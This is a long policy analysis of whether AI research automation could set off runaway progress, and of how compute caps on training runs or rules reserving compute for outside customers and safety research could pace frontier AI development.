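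In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, is more sceptical. Writing on the Noahpinion blog in September 2026, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His range overlaps with the one Cunningham's model gives when it uses METR's survey results, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

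Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. From January to July, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, while Mythos Preview reached the same rate on METR coding tasks that would take about three hours. Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that alone to explain. The data are good evidence that AI could not yet do research alone in July, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop.

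Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related distinction in *Iron Makes Iron*. He calls recursion weak when a technology is an input to making more of itself, as iron tools were for ironworking, and strong when it plans and builds its successor alone. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion in METR's study and almost none of strong recursion. The distinction matters a great deal for human control, but it doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate, because in the growth model the loop's strength can exceed 1 while people still take part and can be below 1 after they have left.

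Experts are similarly split. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed the year before thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. But when METR asked in August 2025 how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, the median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) said 8%.

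### Compute for experiments

Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to a runaway. Many AI ideas take weeks to test on a large number of chips, and a million automated researchers can't make those tests finish sooner. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

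Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, if AI did all the labour but research compute stayed fixed, φ would equal the exponent on labour, 0.55, and progress would accelerate only if λ/β exceeded 1.8. The formula assumes that extra labour can always replace some compute. If it can't, fixed compute would constrain progress more.

Davidson replies that abundant labour would get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could catch bugs before a test began, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and spend weeks studying the results. These savings are real but limited, since a company that already catches every bug can't gain from catching more. His stronger reply is that better prompting, fine-tuning and tools for models often need little compute to develop. He reports that a single such improvement can raise performance in a particular domain by more than a fivefold increase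 in training compute would.

It is hard to say who is right, because nobody has a good measure of how far labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and his colleague Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from company data, but their results were inconclusive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably thinks this work justifies using chips that could otherwise run experiments. AI labour therefore needs scarce compute too, and Ball suggests that rapid growth in this kind of internal inference helps explain Anthropic's acceleration.

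Another difficulty is that some improvements work well only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in a study that Cunningham's group discusses, estimate that pretraining methods have recently improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. If that pattern holds, better algorithms would soon stop helping a company whose training compute had stopped growing. But researchers may have found large-scale methods because they had ever larger computers. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic groups already do.

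### Training data

A model also needs examples or practice tasks to learn from. For maths and much of programming, AI can generate problems in bulk and keep those with answers that a program can check. AI research includes a lot of maths and programming, so the loop could progress to some extent on data that models produce themselves.

Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, doubts that AI could fully automate AI research. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that research also requires good judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running huge computer clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. He expects that collecting it would take months or years, with failed attempts along the way. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for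 frontier developers, says the number of top experts limits how many good environments it can make.

Davidson answers that people learn from far less data than current models need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a better learning method must be possible, and automated researchers might find it. He also expects spending on data to help. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

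Even if a better learning method is possible, it could take a long time to find, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be weakest at finding new methods of this kind. The data shortage seems more likely to slow progress in fields such as law or physical work than in programming. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this outcome, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its broader usefulness grows much more slowly.

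They also describe how a loop could start and then stall. If two processes each use half the compute in training and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process eventually needed no compute. METR saw a small-scale stall when it asked six AI models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People had already made its training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further 1% costing about $2,500, according to The Decoder. The AI agents found some cheap gains, but each run improved little after the first few thousand dollars. This was a hard test because people had already optimised the starting code heavily, but it does suggest that adding more AI labour can stop producing much progress.

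### The length of training runs

A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many of its new ideas, and a large run can take months. Davidson replies that improvements such as better prompting or tools don't need a new run, and that fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute. He adds that a company that finds improvements very quickly can also shorten its runs. If it has a 10,000-fold efficiency gain to build in, it can train for one month rather than three and still keep a gain of more than 3,000-fold.

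A shorter training run is worthwhile only if software is improving fast enough. A developer that waits two months and then trains for one month finishes on the same day as one that starts a three-month run now, but uses a third of the compute. If efficiency triples each year, the two extra months of research make training only about 1.2 times as efficient, which doesn't make up for the lost compute. Software progress would have to be about six times as fast to do so. Long training runs therefore do slow development at present, but they would slow it less if software progress sped up, which is the situation people worry about.

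### Which inputs are scarce enough to limit

Limiting AI labour alone would work poorly, because a company with a capable model can run another copy whenever it has spare chips, and better algorithms reduce the compute each copy needs. Chips are much scarcer, and the world's AI computing capacity grows by about 3.3 times a year, which is fast for heavy industry but slow compared with an AI workforce that might double with each software improvement.

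Tadepalli favours a limit on research compute. Such a limit would have to cover experiments and internal inference as well as final training runs, or a company could move chips to whichever use was not limited. The limit would have less effect if Davidson is right that AI can find good substitutes for large experiments.

Expert data may be just as scarce, but it is harder to limit. Companies can buy it from many contractors or generate it themselves, and the same data can make a model safer or more useful to customers.

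Time is the only input that AI can't produce, so a minimum cycle length would restrain the loop even if λ/β were well above 1, which nobody can currently rule out. It would limit the number of cycles per year but not how much each one adds, so a company could respond by putting more compute and more new ideas into each model.

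## A cap on the compute of a training run

A cap on training runs limits the compute a company can put into each model by forbidding any run that would use more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate the total in advance from the size of the model and of its training data, and an inspector can check that total against the hardware. For example, ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days if they ran at 40% of their top speed.

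Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger legal duties, as Ord explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, together with a revenue test, to decide which firms must meet transparency requirements. A company can exceed any of these thresholds and keep training if it meets the duties. Ord notes that the EU threshold requires oversight only once a model goes on the European market, so it doesn't cover a model that its developer keeps internal.

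### The MIRI draft agreement

Outright prohibition has been proposed before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sketched a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a much fuller text by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would use the same mechanism as pacing, but its compute limits are far lower than pacing would require because it aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

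The draft sets three limits:

- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No post-training run, such as fine-tuning or RL on an already pretrained model, may exceed 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement falls under this limit.
- Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and inspectors must approve it.

Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Developers can also train with less precise numbers, so that each operation requires less computing power. The draft therefore counts the operations performed or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

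Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will later produce more capable models with the same compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights (the parameters needed to run it), took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would already exceed the cap. Between 50 and 100 models were over it by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using these models, since nobody could recall weights that are already public, but the lower limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving them much.

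A company whose best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could use only a hundredth as much compute for each new model. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, its new models would match the old one in just over four years. To prevent this, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. But without them, the number of chips needed to reach a given capability would also fall by two-thirds each year, until inspectors had to worry about consumer computers.

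### How much a fixed cap would slow progress

A government that wanted to pace AI development could instead set the cap at the size of today's largest runs. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and, without a cap, the compute in the largest runs would grow fivefold. Effective compute would then grow 15-fold a year (5 × 3) without the cap and threefold with it.

That doesn't mean progress would be five times slower. Capability scores tend to rise by a steady amount for each doubling of effective compute, so the useful comparison is between logarithms:

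log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41.

Progress would slow to about 41% of its former rate, so what used to take a year would take about two and a half years. If each doubling adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in Cunningham's model, annual progress would fall from about 18 points to about 7.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. Besides the threefold estimate, Cunningham and colleagues list others ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole training process. The table keeps the fivefold growth in compute and varies only the growth in efficiency.

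| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute per year, no cap | Effective compute per year, fixed cap | Capped rate as share of uncapped rate | Time to make one uncapped year's progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 7.5× | 1.5× | 20% | 5.0 years |
| 3× | 15× | 3× | 41% | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 30× | 6× | 53% | 1.9 years |
| 10× | 50× | 10× | 59% | 1.7 years |

These figures assume that the cap takes effect immediately, never rises and applies to everyone. They also assume that runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. Ord cites that rate for pretraining between 2020 and 2024, and thinks it has since fallen by an unknown amount. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. In the threefold case, however, steady growth in training compute still accounts for 59% of the progress.

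*GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that better methods may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities more quickly than they create new ones. If so, the table overstates how fast the frontier would advance under a cap.

The least certain assumption is that efficiency would keep growing at its old rate once training runs stopped growing, because AI could speed it up. If AI assistance made efficiency triple every six months instead of every year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year under the cap, or 81% of the original uncapped rate. A cap that seemed strict at first could therefore lose much of its effect within a few years.

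The company would also keep its chips and could use them for experiments. OpenAI spent roughly 10% of its R&D compute on final training runs in 2024. Moving that compute to experiments would add only about 11% to the compute for experiments, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up software progress by about 5%. The effect would be larger later, because every new chip could go to research instead of to larger runs. Preventing that would require a limit on how companies divide their compute.

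### What past innovations needed

Researchers also need compute to find better methods, so a cap could slow gains in efficiency too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined how much compute researchers had needed for this in the past. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, later co-wrote the draft agreement.

He started with two models that had unusually detailed documentation, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and included their predecessors. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used in these models. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including comparison runs. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some papers didn't give enough detail for an estimate.

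The innovations often needed little compute. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and don't require training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

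Barnett then counted how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under various caps on either total operations or hardware. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A cap on single runs would probably have ruled out even fewer papers, because Barnett added up the compute of all the runs in each paper. A project of 50 small runs could exceed his limit even if no single run came close.

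But the catalogue doesn't show how much progress would still have happened under a cap. It counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations might account for far more or far less than half of the gains. Published papers also tend to leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than Barnett's totals. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so they could have managed with less than they used. The study also covers only pretraining methods that open models used, so it provides little evidence about RL or about unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

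Research is also requiring more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total compute required rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one will need about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Barnett thinks caps at that level might then slow algorithmic progress, even though frontier developers were already using far more in 2025.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

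A method that takes little compute to discover may still need a large training run to be of much benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. At this scale, the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers, gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

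The missing gains seem to depend on size. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continues up to the run sizes of 2023, the switch to early transformers was worth a factor of 352 in compute. A better rule for balancing model size against training data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct.

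A good part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from running known methods at ever larger scale, and a fixed cap would stop that part. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If a cap reduced efficiency growth from the first rate to the second, effective compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 12.5-fold, and progress would fall to about 16% of its former rate. The 16% is probably too low for a cap at today's frontier, because the 1.5-fold estimate comes from much smaller models.

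Researchers might also respond to a cap by looking for methods that suit smaller runs, and the experiments can't show how well that would work. The largest models had only 29 million parameters. The factor of 352 comes from extending a trend far beyond that size, and it is sensitive to how well anyone could have tuned the LSTMs. The study also stops at 2023, before RL became a major part of training. Other estimates of efficiency growth don't settle this either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, assumes in its main calculation that a new method helps equally at every scale, and leaves a direct test to future work.

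The transformer is consistent with both studies. Under Barnett's hardware limit, researchers could have invented it, but without much larger runs they would have missed most of its benefit. They might also have overlooked it, since a method that looks modest in a small test is easy to drop. A cap would therefore probably slow the use of new methods more than their discovery. The 41% is a reasonable middle estimate if AI does not greatly speed up research, but the evidence is also consistent with a much lower figure.

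### Inference and reinforcement learning

Capability can also come from outside pretraining. A developer can spend more compute each time a model answers, so that it reasons for longer or tries many solutions. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can help as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. An earlier version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

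effective orders of magnitude = pretraining + 0.7 × extra inference.

The MIRI draft allows at most 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained at that limit gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and performs almost like a model pretrained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

In practice the gains often level off, and they are largest on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as maths and programming. The developer also has to pay for the extra inference with every use. It couldn't afford 10,000 times more compute for every customer, but it could for a few important problems, which might well include research on its next model.

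Developers could also get around a cap on pretraining by using more compute for RL. Ord reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it built Grok 4, and estimates that the RL took about 10²⁶ FLOP. The two together would come to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cap of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining alone would have allowed the model. Ord thought in 2025 that this much RL had improved Grok 4 rather little, perhaps because RL uses compute very inefficiently.

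Ord is more concerned about a combination of the two, in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long thinking, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it kept improving for 40 days. If the same method worked for language models, each round could be much shorter than the gap between large pretraining runs. Ord isn't sure it would work, because the gains might soon level off or each round might need a larger model, and he had not seen any lab make it work for language models.

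### How a cap could count them

The simplest fix is to count RL as training. The MIRI draft does this by including RL, fine-tuning and self-play in its definition of a training run. But its limit on post-training applies to each run, so a developer could propose several runs of just under 10²³ FLOP one after another. Inspectors could refuse, because each run would be above the 10²² threshold, but the outcome would then depend on their judgement. The definition also doesn't mention the compute that one model uses to write training data for another.

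A tighter rule would cap the total compute used for a model's original pretraining, every later training run, and the inference that produced its training data. Developers would have to keep records across several generations of models, and regulators would have to decide how much of an older model's compute to count toward each of its descendants.

Inference after release is harder to include because its total depends on how people use the model. The same model could be legal for one customer and illegal for another. Ord suggests adapting the existing legal thresholds to cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, as well as models above a smaller amount, such as 10²⁴, if their later training prepares them for heavy use of inference. A cap could similarly set a lower limit for models that developers train to reason at length. Ord warns that this approach would add complexity and blur the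 clear line that makes compute thresholds attractive. He also suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large amount of inference compute, though developers can only run these tests on a model that already exists.

### How far scaling may slow without a cap

A cap matters less if the growth of training runs would soon have slowed anyway. Epoch AI expects it to slow because larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. A company can rent chips worth less than $30 million almost immediately. Buying chips for up to $1 billion takes about half a year, and building a data centre for several billion takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the chip industry would need new factories, which take four to five years to build.

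Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it. Investors also want to see what one increase has earned before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow scaling. Using figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI valued OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion and put its growth at about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

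This forecast is about a company's total compute, and Epoch AI thought the largest runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one to two years if companies gave training a larger share of it. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and the largest run fivefold, the run's share more than doubles each year. Starting from 10%, it would take up all of the compute in less than three years. If total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the more recent estimate for the whole world, this would take about five and a half years.

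Once a training run can't take a larger share of total compute, its compute can grow only as fast as the total. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 6.6-fold a year without a cap. A cap would then leave progress at 58% of the uncapped rate instead of 41%, because the uncapped rate would be lower.

Lead times can be shortened, however. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI says a government willing to spend enough could speed up other projects too. Lead times also don't restrain a company whose data centre is already finished. It can use every chip there for a single run, but a cap would forbid that run if its total compute exceeded the limit.

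## A minimum share of compute for outside customers

A cap on training runs leaves most of a company's research compute unrestricted. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds two Chinese developers to Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final training runs accounted for about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, compared with 10% at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, model-generated training data, and models that the companies never released.

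A government could cover all of this work by regulating how a company divides its compute. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed such a rule in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, a week after the employees' letter. Its members had spent less than a week on the ideas and call them tentative.

### How the rule would work

Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers. At least another 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes, or to outside non-profits that do such research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including pretraining, RL, experiments and the AI agents that write the company's research code.

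The rule limits unreleased models only indirectly. A company could still build a model and keep it private, but the company would have few chips for training it or letting it do research.

Either minimum could slow development if it were high enough. The AI Futures Project combines them because the first keeps revenue coming in and the second gives safety researchers compute they often lack. The group would apply the full rule once a company reaches "Automated Coder", the point at which the company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all favour piloting a moderate version immediately.

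### How developers divide their compute today

Companies rarely publish this split. The table combines press reports, estimates by Epoch AI and figures from one stock-market filing.

| Company and period | Total compute spending | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 26% | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
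| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 40% | about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% | at least 66% |

OpenAI's totals come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the even split in 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relied on a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training, and estimated from its reported profit margin that it spent another $2.7 billion on inference. The last row is firmer because Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated it from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

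The two companies have moved in opposite directions. The share of compute that OpenAI used for research fell between 2024 and 2025. At Anthropic, the share that served paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, although revenue grew 14-fold. Commercial success evidently isn't enough on its own to move a company towards the 70%.

Free users account for most of the remaining uncertainty in Anthropic's 2026 figures. Tom's Hardware estimates that they used up to 7% of the company's compute. If they count as outside customers, Anthropic's external share was at most 34%, and it would have had to double that share to comply. It could probably find buyers for much of the extra capacity, since the prospectus describes customer demand as greater than available compute. Prices might fall, but the company would be selling more of a service that brings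 in far more than it costs to run. A research company with no product or customers would find it harder to comply.

### From 60% to 5%

Suppose that a company spends 60% of its compute on research, close to Anthropic's share in 2025, and has to reduce that to 5%. Its research compute falls by a factor of 60 ÷ 5 = 12. But 5% of a growing total also grows. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after

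log 12 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 2.7 years.

The table follows a company that starts with 100 units of compute.

| Years after the rule starts | Total compute | Research compute at 60% | Research compute at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 | 250 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 625 | 375 | 31 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 938 | 78 |

How much progress slows at first depends on how much of the research AI does. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold cut in research compute slows software progress by a factor of 12^0.45, or about 3, if research labour stays the same. But AI labour runs on the same chips. If AI did all the research and its labour shrank in proportion to the compute, progress would slow by the full factor of 12. At a company where people and AI share the work, the slowdown would be between these two figures.

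Progress slows sharply at first, then recovers towards its old rate. In Jones's growth model, as long as the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. Reserving a fixed share of compute for outside customers reduces research effort once but leaves its growth rate unchanged. The company still stays behind where it would have been, by up to 2.7 years in this example.

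Companies may undo the cut in less than 2.7 years. That figure assumes 2.5-fold annual growth, close to the forecast in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the same group, that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. The leading companies have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). At fourfold annual growth, a company would undo the 12-fold cut in 1.8 years. Anthropic already has contracts for future capacity that total roughly $800 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

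Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the 25% for safety speeds up capability research as much as another 5% of total compute would. Capability research would then effectively get 10% of compute, a sixfold cut from 60%, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would undo that in about two years. The initial cut to capability research is also somewhat smaller than 12-fold, because the 60% in the example includes whatever safety research the company already does.

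A regulator could keep up with growth by tightening the rule. To hold research compute at its reduced level, the 5% would have to fall to 2% after one year, 0.8% after two and 0.3% after three. Small errors would then matter a great deal. A company that passed off 1% of its compute as customer service in the third year would more than double its research compute. An absolute limit on research compute would avoid this problem. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits among the alternatives, but doesn't develop one for compute.

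The shares don't limit the size of any single training run either. If research takes 60% of a company's compute, and final runs take 10% of that, final runs use 6% of the total. Under the rule, a company that stopped experimenting could put its whole 5% into final runs and train models almost as large as before. It would soon run out of tested ideas, but with a backlog it could continue for a while. A share rule therefore mainly restrains experiments and AI labour, and a cap on training runs would complement it.

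### Most of the time comes early

The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Suppose, for illustration, that AI development accelerates, so that three successive stages would take 12 months, 3 months and 1 month. A rule that makes every stage three times as long adds 24 months to the first, 6 to the second and 2 to the third, so three-quarters of the extra time comes in the first stage.

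The group would prefer the reverse because it thinks moving too fast is most dangerous late in the process. It also thinks extra time is worth more then, because more capable models can help with alignment and with governing the transition. It therefore regards a constant share as worse than a well-run system that limits risk directly.

It does give one reason to slow progress early, while capability is low. If a company can't prevent rivals from stealing its models or training on their outputs, each advance soon spreads to others. Slowing early gives such a company time to improve its security before it builds more dangerous models.

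A government could also raise the minimum shares as models improve. The AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure the capability of frontier models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares accordingly. This could shift more of the slowdown to the later stages, but the rule would then depend on good capability tests as well as on counting chips.

Ending the rule also carries a risk. The company in the example keeps all its chips, so if the rule lapsed after three years, it could raise its research compute from 78 units to 938 almost at once. The AI Futures Project warns that spare compute could lead to very fast progress when an international agreement collapses. It worries less about this happening with a domestic rule, which it expects to be short-lived. But the size of the jump depends only on the two shares, so it would also be 12-fold after one year.

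### The 100% version

If the minimum for outside customers were 100%, the company would have to idle any chip that wasn't serving them. It couldn't train models, run experiments or use its own models for research. The public would keep the existing models, so the rule would pause work on improving them without shutting them down.

The AI Futures Project offers the 100% rule as a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation, until it has rules that let training resume. The rule is simpler to check because any training is a violation, whereas under the 70% rule an inspector has to decide which of three categories each workload belongs to. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far away, the group thinks it might be better to skip the pause and start with a milder rule.

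A full pause is simple, but safety researchers would lose their compute too. The group would like to exempt them, though someone would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, a difficulty that a full pause avoids.

A pause would also not stop all progress. A company that expected one could generate and store large amounts of training data beforehand. During the pause, its staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project considers these the biggest weaknesses, and replies only that companies still couldn't train a frontier model. That is a fair answer for a short pause, but after a long one, a company might restart with years of stored ideas and data.

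### Why companies would have to publish the safety research

To enforce a rule that reserves compute for safety research, a regulator would need a way to identify that research. This is hard because much of the work makes models both safer and more useful. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably does both. The company running an experiment would also know more about it than the regulator, and would have a reason to describe its ordinary research as safety work.

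The AI Futures Project tries to remove that reason by proposing that companies be required to publish the results of everything they run on the safety share and, by default, the code. A company could still use those chips to look for a better training method, but it would pay for the whole search and then have to share the method with all its competitors. The regulator would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. Outside readers could also spot flagrant abuse.

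However, having to publish everything could make the research worse. Safety experiments are most informative when researchers run them on the newest models with the methods the company actually uses. Under a publication requirement, the company will probably keep its best code out of those experiments and give its safety researchers something older. The public would then get a lot of research on systems that frontier companies no longer use.

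As a compromise, companies could withhold some kinds of code with an auditor's advance approval, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask for further redactions case by case. The auditor would see the full records and make sure that the company publishes any progress on capability. This brings back some of the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid, since the auditor has to recognise progress on capability to insist that it be published. But the auditor's mistakes would matter less than under a rule without publication, because most of the work would be public.

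The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until they produced useful safety research without too much progress on capability, and only then raise the share towards 25%.

That gradual start also seems wise because it isn't obvious that safety researchers could make good use of a quarter of OpenAI's compute at short notice, though some of their work needs a great deal. A quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 would have been about $4 billion, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026.

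The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that it considers competitive with its own scheme. The research would stay private. Auditors would confirm that it concerned safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its main models. The government would then set the share based on that estimate. This would protect the company's secrets and let researchers use its newest methods, but it would rely entirely on the kind of judgement that publication is supposed to replace.

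### Ways around the customer share

External inference can produce training data. An outside firm could pay for access to the model, have it attempt a million programming tasks, grade the results and sell the best ones back to the developer. The attempts would count towards the 70% even though they were part of the developer's RL. The AI Futures Project would therefore have developers agree not to buy any data generated by AI outside the company.

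That promise is hard to define. Developers buy practice tasks and worked solutions from contractors, whose experts presumably use AI too. A strict ban would cut off much of this supply. A loose one would let contractors have people lightly edit a model's output and then sell it as expert work.

A developer could also train on its records of what customers asked and how the model answered, and a rule that pushes compute towards customers would give it more of these records. The proposed remedy is for the developer to promise not to train on customer data or anything else it keeps from external inference. The developer would then lose useful information about how its models fail in ordinary use, some of which bears on safety.

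Neither practice would show up in a simple count of chips. The proposal relies instead on whistleblowers and on auditors with employee-like access.

Efficiency gains by human researchers are harder to stop. Some innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no computation, so people could have found them even under the strictest share rule. More efficient inference also allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips within the 5%. The proposal allows these gains. The AI Futures Project lists limits on what human researchers may do among its other options, but these would be far more intrusive than a rule about chips.

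Developers could also exploit the definition of a company's compute. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines. Epoch AI estimates that the machines Microsoft used for OpenAI's models may have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If a developer with 100 units of compute could also count 25 units that a partner runs for customers, its 5% for research would be 6.25 units instead of 5, a quarter more without any new chips. A regulator could prevent this by counting only chips that the developer can move to research.

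The same problem is larger for Google and Meta, whose AI labs share chips with advertising, cloud services and other businesses. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab uses about half of its parent's compute. If the 5% applied to the whole parent, the lab could do about twice as much research as under a rule for the lab alone.

The rule's effect would also depend on how it measured compute. If it counted chips, a company could give customers its oldest ones and keep the fastest for research. If it counted operations, inefficient research could occupy a larger share of the chips than its share of operations. Denain and Wu note that chips tend to do less work during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments used chips half as intensively as customer service did, experiments that made up 5% of the operations could occupy almost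 10% of the chips. Counting capacity, with each chip weighted by its speed, would avoid both problems.

Despite these openings, a share rule leaves officials relatively little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project points out that the same percentages apply to every frontier company, and that it is easier to catch a corrupt official who ignores a violation than one who makes a biased judgement about risk.

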